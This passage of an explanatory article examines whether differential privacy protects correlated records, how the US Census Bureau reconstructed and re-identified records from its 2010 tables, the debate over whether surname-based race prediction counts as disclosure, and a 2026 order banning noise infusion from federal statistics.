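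Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a good definition of privacy should require hiding the evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data. Differential privacy hides the effect of one record. They said the two are equivalent only if the records are independent, meaning that you can't learn anything about one person from another's record. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends there. Deleting Bob's account and his own friendships leaves the link between Alice and Charlie in place, although it wouldn't exist without him.

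In an invented case, ten relatives, including a woman called Ada, share a house, and an infection is so contagious that either all ten have had it or none has. An attacker knows this, knows every record from outside the house, and puts the chance that the family has had the infection at 10 percent. A clinic publishes the total number of cases at ε = 0.5. Because the family's infection would change the total by ten rather than one, a published figure can be up to e^5, or about 148, times as likely if they have had it as if they haven't. The attacker's estimate can therefore rise from 10 percent to 94.3 percent, the same limit that ε = 5 would set if the infection changed the total by only one.

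If Ada withdraws her record, the total changes by nine, and the attacker's estimate can still reach 90.9 percent. Differential privacy guarantees that her decision makes little difference, but it doesn't stop the attacker from inferring her secret.

Dwork's 2006 paper had already given e^(εc) as the limit for a group of c people. It says that protection should be expected to fail as groups grow, since the aim is to publish facts about large groups. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, however, considered this a flaw, and in 2012 they wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". They proposed a framework called Pufferfish, in which the designer states which facts are to stay secret and what the attacker may believe about how the data arose, including how the records are related.

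Pufferfish was difficult to use. According to *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016), which tried to apply it to data such as one person's physical activity over time, the main challenge was a lack of suitable methods for adding the noise. Other researchers tried to modify differential privacy itself. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about a 2016 paper, Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty describe an attack on real data from Gowalla, a service on which people shared their locations with friends. They used the friendships to infer sensitive facts about a user's location from differentially private answers. Their remedy adds more noise when two people's records depend more closely on each other. This requires knowing how strong the dependence is, and they list estimating it as a problem for future work. If the agency underestimates it, people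 get less protection than they were told they would.

### Secrets from you and secrets about you

Mittal and colleagues had written that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" that records are independent. Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, replied in the comments under their post that this was untrue. He wrote that the guarantee holds whether or not records are related, but that it "only conceals the data *from* each individual" and not the data about each individual. He considered it a different goal to protect a secret that others can work out even when its subject withholds their own data. He doubted that this goal should count as privacy, and asked whether learning that smoking is bad for most people violates the privacy of a particular smoker.

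Mittal replied that removing his own genome from a database might not protect him if a close relative's stayed in. McSherry agreed, but called it a "fun ethical question" whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep their own genes secret. "In a very real sense, your genomic information is not *your* secret," he wrote. Mittal accepted the distinction between the two kinds of secret, but he still worried that engineers apply differential privacy to social, genetic and communication data without considering that distinction, so users may not get the protection they expect.

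McSherry's reply does answer the claim that differential privacy needs independent records. Tschantz and colleagues make the point precise by treating the guarantee as a statement about cause and effect. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's health affects the published result through her own answer and through Byron's, because he may have inherited the disease from her. Together the two effects can be twice as large as the limit for one person. But if an experimenter changed only Ada's answer, Byron's would stay the same, and the effect on the result would be within the limit. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about families, though the stronger claim that the result will reveal little about Ada's health does require one.

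In the reply, McSherry concedes the objection to that stronger claim and narrows the promise from "nobody will learn your secret" to "nobody will learn it because you took part". This was not a retreat from anything the inventors had written, since Dwork's 2006 paper had made only the narrower promise. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *A Note on Differential Privacy*, had also explained that, whatever background knowledge an attacker has, they end up believing nearly the same things as they would have if your data had been left out. They could still learn a great deal about you in both cases.

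The narrower promise still leaves some cases unclear. It isn't obvious whether the friendship between Alice and Charlie is data from Bob, who brought it about, or only from the two of them. In a census, one resident often fills in the form for a whole household, so the data from one person may occupy several records. An agency has to decide whether to protect the record, the person or the household before its ε has a definite meaning. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later worked with the definition they had criticized. Both co-wrote *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), a guide to interpreting such guarantees whose main application is the 2020 census.

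McSherry called the broader goal of stopping people from inferring things about you "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten. He challenged its supporters to explain why it counts as privacy when it would prevent people from using data and hinder science. In 2019 Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit response. They saw a use for both views. The narrower promise suits a person deciding whether to take part in a study, and the broader one matters to the participants as a group. Their example is a neural network that learned to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If the researchers had trained it with differential privacy, each participant could have been sure that their own photograph had little effect on how well it worked. Anyone with the model and a photograph could still have used it on them, or on someone who had never heard of the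 study. A person who feared this would gain almost nothing by declining to take part, and would have to persuade the other participants to decline as well.

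## What the reconstruction of the 2010 census showed, 2018 to 2026

The US Census Bureau tried Dinur and Nissim's attack on its own tables from the 2010 census, concluded that its old protections had failed, and adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics replied that the attack did little better than guessing, and the dispute was mainly about what to compare the attack with.

### Seven people on one block

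*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) explains the method with an invented block of seven residents. A statistical agency publishes these figures about them.

| Group | Number | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
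| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black females | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The agency withholds any row that would cover only one or two people, such as the rows for Black males or single adults. A patient reader can still work out all seven residents by hand from the remaining rows.

The four Black residents have a mean age of 48.5, so their ages add up to 194. The three Black females have a mean age of 36.7, so theirs add up to 110. The fourth Black resident is therefore a male aged 194 − 110 = 84, although the agency withheld the row on Black males to protect him.

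The median age of the three Black females is 36. The median age of the four Black residents is 51, halfway between the two middle ages, so the other middle age is 66. That leaves 8 for the youngest. The ages of the three males add up to 132, and subtracting the Black male's 84 leaves 48 for the two white males. Since the median age of the males is 30, these two are 30 and 18. The white residents' ages add up to 72, so the last resident, a white woman, is 24. The four married adults' ages add up to 216 and have a median of 51, which fits only the residents aged 30, 36, 66 and 84.

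Garfinkel and colleagues gave the problem to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The solver found these seven people in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and confirmed that no other group fit the table.

Withholding more rows gives limited protection. Without the row on Black females, two sets of residents fit, and in the second set the ages are 2, 12, 24, 30, 36, 72 and 90. If the agency instead withholds the rows on females and males, eight sets fit, but the four Black residents are the same in all eight because the other rows determine them.

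### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many of these covered single census blocks, the smallest areas the census uses, some of which have only one resident.

The Bureau protected the data mainly by swapping records between households. It selected some households, favoring those that stood out in small blocks, and exchanged their records with those of nearby households that had the same number of people and adults. It then made all its tables from the swapped file, so even a perfect reconstruction would recover the swapped records rather than the original answers. The Bureau kept both the original and swapped files confidential.

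Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, described the attack in *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), written for a lawsuit over census records. His team used about 6.2 billion of the published statistics. The tables for blocks gave counts by sex and age, by race, and by Hispanic ethnicity, as well as by sex and age within each race. They put most adults into age groups, many of them five years wide. The tables for census tracts, which contain many blocks, gave ages in single years.

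The team turned every published count into an equation and used commercial software to find records that satisfied all the equations. Each rebuilt record had a block, a sex, an age, a race and an ethnicity, but no name. To attach names, the team used data that the Bureau had bought from five companies around 2010. It linked a rebuilt record to a named person if the two had the same block and sex, and ages within a year of each other. An attacker who did this would add a race and an ethnicity to each name. The team then checked the results against the original census answers.

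| Result | Share of the 2010 population |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt record correct in every respect | 46.5% |
| Rebuilt record correct, allowing a year's error in age | 71.0% |
| Rebuilt record linked to a name in the commercial data | 45% (138 million people) |
| Link confirmed as correct | 17% (52 million people) |

The last two rows mean that 38 percent of the links were correct. Much of the failure came from poor commercial data, so the team also tried the attack with the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. This imitates an attacker with the best possible information, such as another government agency. This version produced 238 million links, of which 179 million, or about three in four, were correct. The correct links covered 58 percent of the population.

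In a 2018 presentation, the U.S. Census Bureau called the risk of re-identification small. By 2021, Abowd was calling the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

### How well would a guess do?

None of these figures came with a baseline for chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) tried to supply one in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. Then they drew another 10,000 random combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. Someone in the block matched in 52.6 percent of cases. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates, they expected random guesses to match a real resident 40.9 percent of the time, not far below the Bureau's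 46.5 percent.

They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. If the solver were producing the matches, small blocks should be easier to match. Chance explains the pattern well, because a random guess of a 43-year-old woman is likely to match someone in a block of 1,000 people.

The simulation inflated the score for guessing because it allowed any number of guesses to match the same resident. If only one of a block's 20 residents is a man of 40, someone who guesses "a man of 40" for all 20 would score 20 matches instead of one. The Bureau's later work allowed each resident to match only one rebuilt record.

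Swapping also helps explain the low match rate in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, it had changed so much that the swapped file matched the original answers for only 74.0 percent of people, even when age just had to fall in the same age group. The reconstruction also matched 74.0 percent, so the solver had recovered the swapped file about as well as anyone could, and the remaining errors came from the swapping.

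Still, the objection that the Bureau had no baseline was correct, and *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) made it harder to dismiss. Francis guessed that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block, which required only their address. For 98 percent of people, these guesses were right 75 percent of the time on average. The Bureau's attack reached the same accuracy for 85 percent of people and also required each person's age and sex. For 11 percent of people, Francis's guess was almost certain to be right, because everyone on their block had the same race and ethnicity.

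Francis made his guesses from a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with its new noise, but the noise barely affected the guesses. Either inferring someone's race this accurately was a breach, and the new system did not prevent it, or it wasn't a breach, and the accuracy of the old attack did not show that the old system had failed. Francis took the second view because the Bureau had said it wanted people to be able to draw conclusions about groups, and he called his own method a "non-attack".

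### Many solutions, and records without names

Another objection, raised by Muralidhar (2022) in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, was that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the 2010 tables, and each assigns different identities to the records. The Bureau had examined only one. Muralidhar wrote that a claim to have re-identified a person is highly suspect unless most reconstructions agree about that person.

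Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer went on to argue in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) that a reconstruction's accuracy is a poor measure of how many people an attacker could identify, because the rebuilt records have no names. In the Bureau's own results, 71 percent of the rebuilt records were correct if age could be off by a year, but the Bureau correctly attached names to only 17 percent of the population.

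The number of possible reconstructions is a poor measure of how much they differ. Suppose that in each of 1,000 blocks, the tables fit two possible sets of residents, which differ only in one person's race. There are then 2^1000 possible reconstructions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet any two of them differ only in the race of at most 1,000 people.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much the solutions could differ. It used 34 sets of tables and 38 age groups, which were single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges above that. The published tables give the exact number of males and females in each age group on each block, so only race and ethnicity can vary between solutions. Only one solution was possible for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to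 97 million people. Nationally, no other solution could differ from the paper's on more than 20.1 percent of the records.

An attacker can do the same calculation, because it requires no confidential data. More tables make it more powerful. With 32 sets of tables instead of 34, only 83 million people lived in blocks with a single solution. The calculation resolves most of the objection about multiple solutions if the attacker needs only age groups, but it doesn't resolve the objection about names, which depends on how well the attacker can link the records.

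### People unlike their neighbors

Abowd and colleagues conceded much of the critics' case about the missing baseline. They compared their attack with two ways of guessing a person's race and ethnicity. One was to pick the most common combination on the person's block, and the other was to pick at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's residents. Over the whole population, the attack did about as well as the first method, and slightly worse when it used the commercial data.

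They argued that the overall figure hides the people most at risk. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right for 90 percent of people but wrong for the Asian resident. If an attacker correctly infers that resident's race, the information has probably come from their own census answers.

One real example is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents, 12 Black and four white. One table shows that exactly one male on the block is aged 67 to 69. Another, covering only white residents, also shows one male in that age range. Anyone who knows the man's address, sex and age can therefore tell that the swapped file lists him as white.

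Suppose the Bureau had left his record out. The tables would show 12 Black residents and three white ones. Someone who guessed the majority race would say he is Black, and someone who guessed in proportion to the counts would be right 3 times in 15, or 20 percent of the time. The difference between 20 percent and certainty comes from his own record.

Abowd and colleagues then looked at everyone who lived on a block with a single solution, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and differed from the majority in race or ethnicity.

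| Whose race and ethnicity the attacker infers | Attacker's information | Reconstruction right | Majority guess right | Proportional guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unlike their neighbors | Commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unlike their neighbors | Census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

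This is strong evidence that the tables leaked individual answers, and neither Ruggles and Van Riper nor Francis had tested this group. However, the leak is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, an attacker could infer the answers of 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy. The attacker with census-quality data could link only 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record, and correctly inferred the answers of 2.3 million. With the commercial data, the attacker correctly inferred the answers of 560,000.

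The Bureau also used the confidential answers to pick out these people. An outsider would see only that a rebuilt record differs from the majority on its block, and the Bureau might have swapped that record in from somewhere else. An outsider therefore could not be quite 95 percent confident in a particular case.

The attack was less accurate when it included people who shared their sex and age group with someone else on the block. If two women in their early thirties live on the same block and differ in race, the attacker may attach the wrong record to each. Among all the people on single-solution blocks who differed from the majority, the attack was right 65 percent of the time with commercial data, compared with 2 percent for the majority guess and 17 percent for the proportional guess.

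Race is often visible and easy to learn elsewhere, and Ruggles and Van Riper doubted that anyone would go to so much trouble to get it from the census. Abowd and colleagues answered that race was only an illustration. Other census answers could reveal that someone was in a same-sex marriage, had adopted a child or had more people living in the home than the lease allowed. But Abowd and colleagues did not reconstruct households, so they did not measure how accurately an attacker could learn such facts.

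### Ranking records by confidence

Ruggles and Van Riper had also argued that an intruder couldn't tell which inferences were true. On a block with a single solution, an intruder can at least tell that the rebuilt record matches the swapped file. For cases with many solutions, Dick, Dwork and colleagues offered a different answer in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023).

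Their program starts with random records and adjusts them until they fit the published statistics as closely as possible. It repeats this many times from different starting points, then ranks each rebuilt record by how often it appears. A record that appears often is probably one that the statistics require.

The researchers also compared their ranking with a baseline that an attacker could build from knowledge of the wider population alone, listing its most common kinds of people first. Many of these kinds would appear in the data by chance. The ranking from the published statistics did significantly better, so those statistics revealed something about the particular people in the data, beyond what is typical of the wider population.

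A ranking like this makes a reconstruction more dangerous even if most of it is wrong, because an attacker could concentrate on the records at the top. But the ranking only estimates whether a record is in the data. The attacker still has to find out whose record it is, so the distinction that Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer drew still applies.

### How the 2020 census added noise

For the 2020 census, the Bureau considered stronger swapping and withholding more tables before it chose a system based on differential privacy. The system works down from the whole country through states, counties and smaller areas to blocks, adding random noise to the counts at each level. It then adjusts the results so that no count is negative or fractional, and so that the counts for smaller areas add up to those for the larger areas that contain them.

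The noise follows a whole-number version of the bell curve, so large errors are rare. When Francis compared a noisy version of the 2010 tables with the published ones, most counts of the largest racial group on a block differed by fewer than ten people.

According to Abowd, the only figures that received no noise were the total population of each state and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number of occupied group quarters of each type, such as dormitories and prisons. In 2010 the Bureau had also left the total and adult populations of every block unchanged. The new system adds noise to both, which makes it harder to link rebuilt records to names.

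Abowd and colleagues tested the new system by applying it to the 2010 answers and repeating the attack with commercial data. For people unlike their neighbors, the share of correct inferences fell from 95.4 percent to 21.7 percent, about the same as a proportional guess. The result for this group contradicts Francis's suspicion that the attack would do about as well on the new tables as on the old ones.

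Swapping did not work nearly as well. When the researchers swapped 5 percent of homes, the attack was right about 98 percent of the time for this group. When they swapped half, it was still right 76 percent of the time, and most of the statistics were much less accurate than with the new noise. The 1980 census rules for withholding tables would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts.

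These results apply to one attack. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the system may be vulnerable to undiscovered attacks. Differential privacy is supposed to protect against those too, but how well depends on ε.

### An ε of 17

In June 2021 the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the population counts in the redistricting tables and 2.47 for the housing counts, a total of 19.61. The more detailed tables released in 2023 added to this total.

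These are very large values. At ε = 17.14, the factor e^ε by which a release may multiply an attacker's odds is about 28 million. For an attacker who starts with a 10 percent guess,

odds after the release ≤ 28,000,000 × 1/9 ≈ 3,100,000

which is a chance of more than 99.9999 percent. Taken by itself, this limit allows someone to go from a weak guess to near certainty.

However, the limit describes an extremely unlikely event. No finite limit holds in every case with bell-curve noise, so the Bureau's guarantee allows a one-in-ten-billion chance of exceeding it. The Bureau also states the amount of noise in another unit, ρ (rho), which was 2.56 for the population counts and can be used to calculate a more typical result. Suppose an attacker knows every record but one, uses every noisy population count in the redistricting tables, and has guessed correctly. The factor will then typically be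 no more than about e^2.56, or 13, which would raise a 10 percent guess to about 59 percent. If the attacker began with two equally likely answers, they could pick the right one at most about 87 percent of the time.

Real attackers know much less about everyone else, so they would usually do worse. Many secrets also affect only some of the counts. For example, an attacker might know that a woman lives in a small group of blocks and want to find out which one. Moving her between these blocks changes their counts but not those for the county, the state or the country, so only the part of the total ε that the Bureau allocated to blocks limits what the attacker can learn.

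An 87 percent chance is still a weak guarantee for someone with a serious secret, even though few attackers could come close to it. The calculation also leaves out the figures published without noise. The claim that the 2020 system protects people in practice therefore rests more on the Bureau's test of a known attack than on the system's ε. An ε is still useful because the Bureau can publish its settings and anyone can calculate the worst case, whereas it had to keep its swapping rates secret.

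Francis could have guessed the most common race on a block at any value of ε, because his guesses depend on counts that hardly change when one person leaves the data.

### Answers that leaked and answers anyone could predict

Abowd and colleagues count an inference about a person as a leak only if the attacker needed that person's own record to make it, which is the idea behind differential privacy. Guessing that a resident of Lincoln County, West Virginia, is white is a prediction, not a leak, because 96.7 percent of residents identified only as white in 2020 and the guess is just as likely to be right for someone who never filled in the census form.

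The majority guess on a block is the same kind of prediction, however accurate it is. The Bureau's most widely quoted figures, the 52 million and 179 million people it re-identified, include both predictions and leaks. When the Bureau repeated the attack with the commercial data and slightly different matching rules, the reconstruction produced 68 million correct links and the majority guess produced 76 million. These totals don't show how many of the correct inferences depended on people's own answers.

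The single-solution blocks are evidence of a leak, because an attacker can recover every resident's record in the swapped file, by age group, and know that it is right. But for most of the 97 million people on those blocks, a neighbor would have guessed the same race and ethnicity. The extra harm falls mainly on people who differ from their neighbors. Of those on blocks with fewer than 100 residents, 23.8 million were in groups for which the attack was right more than half the time, at least 32.6 percentage points more often than a proportional guess. The Bureau had meant swapping to protect people who stood out in this way, but it concentrated the swaps on the smallest blocks, and many such people lived on larger ones.

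## Whether predicting a person's race from census tables is a disclosure, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, two years before Abowd and colleagues distinguished leaks from predictions, a group of political scientists and statisticians predicted the race of millions of voters from census tables containing the Bureau's new noise. They found that the noise made almost no difference to their predictions. They considered this a weakness of the new system, while its defenders said it was working as intended.

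### Guessing race from a surname and an address

In voting-rights cases, US courts want evidence that voters of different races prefer different candidates. Most states' voter lists don't record race, so expert witnesses predict it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, give the formula. For a voter with surname n who lives on block g, it is

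P(race | n, g) = P(n | race) × P(race | g) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(n | race) is the share of people of that race who have the surname, taken mainly from the Census Bureau's national surname list. P(race | g) is that race's share of the block's residents, from the census tables. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the block's racial makeup as the prior and the surname as the evidence. It assumes that, within a race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That isn't quite true, since Vietnamese and Indian families both count as Asian but often live in different neighborhoods.

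Suppose, with invented numbers, that Denise lives on a block of 100 people. Her surname belongs to 12 in 10,000 Black Americans but only 1 in 10,000 white or Hispanic Americans.

| Race | Residents of the block | People with the surname, per 10,000 | Product | Prediction for Denise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 1 | 70 | 21.9% |
| Black | 20 | 12 | 240 | 75.0% |
| Hispanic | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.1% |

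A stranger who knew only the census counts for Denise's block would put the chance that she is Black at 20 percent. Adding her surname raises the estimate to 75 percent. If she is Black and the Bureau had left out her record, the block would show 19 Black residents and the estimate would be 74 percent. If she moved to a block with 95 white, three Black and two Hispanic residents, the estimate would drop to 27 percent.

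### A test on 5.8 million voters

Kenny and colleagues tried the method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They could check the predictions because North Carolina is one of six southern states whose public voter files include the race that voters reported. They used three versions of the 2010 block data: the published tables, which the Bureau had protected by swapping, and two trial versions with the new noise, one at an ε of 12.2 and the other at 4.5. They expected the noise to make the predictions much worse.

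| Names used | Wrong with the published tables | Wrong at ε = 12.2 | Wrong at ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| First and last | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| First, middle and last | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

About 70 percent of the voters were white, so calling everybody white would have been wrong about 30 percent of the time. The method was wrong far less often, with or without the noise, perhaps because small changes in a block's counts change the predictions only slightly. In the invented block, if noise changed the count of Black residents from 20 to 23, the prediction for Denise would move only from 75 percent to 77.5 percent.

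The first version of the paper concluded that the noisy data "may not provide universal privacy protection". It also found that the noise made the data worse for drawing voting districts. In the data, the noise moved people from racially mixed precincts into more uniform ones, and it prevented mapmakers from equalizing district populations as strictly as courts require. Since the noise caused these problems and had no clear benefit, the paper recommended going back to swapping.

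Ten specialists, several of them inventors of differential privacy, replied on June 3, 2021 that the predictions did not compromise privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) compared them to inferring that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer. The specialists argued that the surname method captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population. The prediction for a woman changes if she moves or changes her name, so they held that it isn't about her as an individual. In their view, Kenny and colleagues had only confirmed that the noisy tables were still good for statistics.

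Kenny and colleagues later admitted that some of their wording had been too strong. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2022), they agreed that accurate predictions don't violate differential privacy, but said courts and the public may care about a different kind of privacy. They proposed looking at absolute disclosure risk, meaning the chance that someone can work out a person's trait by combining the release with whatever else they know.

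To measure what the census adds to this risk, they compared predictions from names alone with predictions that also used the block tables, now with the Bureau's final noise settings. With last names only, adding the tables cut the error rate from 40.9 to 15.5 percent, but 40.9 percent is a poor baseline because guessing that everyone is white produces fewer errors. With full names, the baseline is more reasonable, and the tables still cut the error rate from 19.0 to 10.2 percent. So the census tables help a stranger guess someone's race, even with the noise. On average, the tables changed the estimated probability of a voter's actual race by a factor of 14 for Asian voters and about 2 for white voters.

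They noted that even much larger factors would not violate the Bureau's guarantee, because an ε of 19.61 allows factors up to 328 million. But the surname method relies mostly on the neighbors' records, so factors like these could also occur under a much stricter ε.

They also quoted a report the Bureau had commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON reasoned that a census is supposed to include everyone, so revealing that someone's record is in it harms nobody. It concluded that the Bureau "should be focused on inferential disclosure risk". But differential privacy hides a record's contents as well as its presence. JASON's alternative is also close to Dalenius's definition, which no useful table can satisfy.

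### When the guess depends on the person's own answer

In 2023, current and former Census Bureau officials argued that reconstructing records is disclosure and that the surname method is only statistical inference. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) replied in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations* that "reconstruction is a form of statistical inference". Reconstruction uses the constraints that published tables impose, while the surname method uses outside data and Bayes' rule. Combining them would predict better than either alone. The researchers added that the Bureau's own attack on the 2010 tables had not measured disclosure as the officials now defined it. This is a fair criticism of the Bureau's best-known figures, which did not separate leaks from predictions.

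The surname formula can produce both kinds of guess. Suppose Denise is the only Black resident on a block of ten, and the other nine are white. With exact tables, the products are 9 for white and 12 for Black, so the formula gives a 57 percent chance that she is Black. Without her record, it gives zero, whereas on the block of 100 her record changed the prediction by one percentage point.

Bun and colleagues are therefore right about the larger block, but they are right about the smaller one only if noise keeps readers from telling whether it has one Black resident or none. An error rate averaged over 5.8 million voters can't show how often each situation occurs. Some of those voters must have moved to their block after 2010, so its tables contained nothing about them.

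Denise may not care whether the prediction relied on her census record or her neighbors'. If a landlord who doesn't want Black tenants runs applicants' names and addresses through the formula and turns her away, she loses the apartment either way. She would have lost it even if she had never filled in a census form. Kenny and colleagues similarly say that someone can discriminate by using an accurate proxy for race.

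The source of the guess does affect what the Bureau could have done to prevent it. Adding noise to the tables can hide Denise's record, but to stop a guess based on her neighbors, the Bureau would have to publish less about race in small areas, which would also deprive voting-rights plaintiffs of evidence. A law against housing discrimination applies to the landlord however he made his guess.

The noise was never meant to stop guesses based on neighbors, so the North Carolina test isn't evidence that the noise failed. The test also isn't a reason to prefer swapping, because the swapped tables allowed equally good predictions and swapping protected people unlike their neighbors much less.

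### What the census law protects

The legal question is whether such a prediction reveals anything that the Bureau must keep confidential. Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code forbids any publication that would let someone identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". If Denise reported her race on the form, she furnished that answer. A stranger who guesses her race from her surname and her neighbors has not identified her answer, even if the guess matches it. On this reading, the section protects the data people furnish but not facts that others infer about them, much as McSherry described differential privacy.

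The section could be read more widely, because it doesn't specify how someone would have to identify the data. A reader who deduces from two tables that the only man in his late sixties on a block is white has also made an inference, and the Bureau regards that as the sort of exposure it must prevent. If an inference made with certainty counts, it isn't obvious why one made with 95 percent confidence shouldn't, and the section sets no threshold. But even the wider reading has to start from an answer that somebody gave, so it would be hard to extend to the 75 percent prediction for Denise, which would be almost the same if she hadn't answered.

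The word "furnished" also raises questions about people who never respond. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* (2026) explains that the Bureau may ask a neighbor or landlord about them and, if that fails, may fill in the missing people by imputation. If Denise's landlord answered for her, the landlord furnished the data, so the section protects it. If the Bureau imputed her record, nobody furnished it, so the section seems not to cover it.

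### From Alabama's lawsuit to a ban on noise

In March 2021 Alabama sued to keep differential privacy out of the data that states use to draw voting districts, and 16 other states supported the suit. Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) recounts that a court denied the request that June, Alabama dropped the case, and the Census Bureau released the data in August.

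Alabama had argued that differential privacy "inhibits a State's right to draw fair lines". Cianfarani and Cohen tested this claim on millions of computer-generated district maps in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) and concluded that, at least for state legislatures, it "lacks support". They also found that legal cutoffs can magnify the effect of noise, because a small error can push a district over a limit. Kenny and colleagues had meanwhile repeated their tests with the Bureau's final settings. The largest population error in the congressional districts they studied fell from 2,164 people to 319, but they still found bias in the precincts that mapmakers use to build districts.

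On June 4, 2026, the Trump administration went much further than Alabama had asked. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) bans noise infusion from every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The preferred method is now coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding numbers, merging groups or giving ranges. The agencies may suppress figures only when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would remove most of the product's accuracy or usefulness. The order also states that it must not be read to conflict with any law, so section 9 still applies.

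The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Bureau therefore can't return to swapping, which Kenny and colleagues recommended in 2021. The ban presumably also rules out the cell key method that European agencies use, since that method changes counts at random.

The Bureau defends the order by saying that accurate statistics are its top priority and that noise had led to concerns that the figures were less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public, 2026). According to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026), supporters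 also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that modern methods often give more accurate figures than rounding does. This is plausible, since rounding a count to the nearest ten typically changes it by about three, which is about as much as differentially private noise does at ε = 0.5. But with rounding, readers know the true count is within five of the published one, whereas noise occasionally changes a count by more than that.

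### Breweries and bottlers

Coarsening can weaken guesses based on a person's neighbors, which noise didn't do in North Carolina. If the Bureau published race only for Denise's whole county, and the county was 80 percent white, 15 percent Black and 5 percent Hispanic, the surname formula would give her a 68 percent chance of being Black on either of her two blocks. Neither strangers nor people studying segregation could then use the differences between blocks.

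However, merging groups doesn't reliably hide a single record, because readers can combine the totals. Dwork and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *An American privacy emergency* by extending an example from Nathan Goldschlag. If a county has one brewery, publishing the county's number of brewery workers reveals how many people that brewery employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the other's. Federal law protects businesses' answers as well as people's, so the agency has to merge or withhold some counts.

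In the extended example, the county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The agency might publish these staff totals (the numbers are invented), each covering two firms.

| Group | Workers |
|---|---|
| Beer-related firms in North Bend | 42 |
| Beer-related firms in South Bend | 44 |
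| Breweries in the county | 48 |
| Bottlers in the county | 38 |
| Publicly owned beer-related firms | 56 |

The two breweries have 48 workers and the two publicly owned firms have 56. Adding these gives 104, which counts the North Bend brewery twice. Subtracting the 44 workers at the two South Bend firms leaves 60, so the North Bend brewery has 30 workers. Subtraction then gives 12 at the North Bend bottler, 18 at the South Bend brewery and 26 at the South Bend bottler.

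Dwork and colleagues conclude that the order is incompatible with the Bureau's duty to publish useful data and keep answers confidential. The example shows that grouping can fail even when no total covers fewer than two firms. But the order also permits rounding. If the agency rounded every total to the nearest ten, the same calculation would give 35 workers instead of 30. It could also withhold the total for publicly owned firms. Either remedy removes information, and staff would have to check thousands of overlapping tables for such combinations.

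### The order in late 2026

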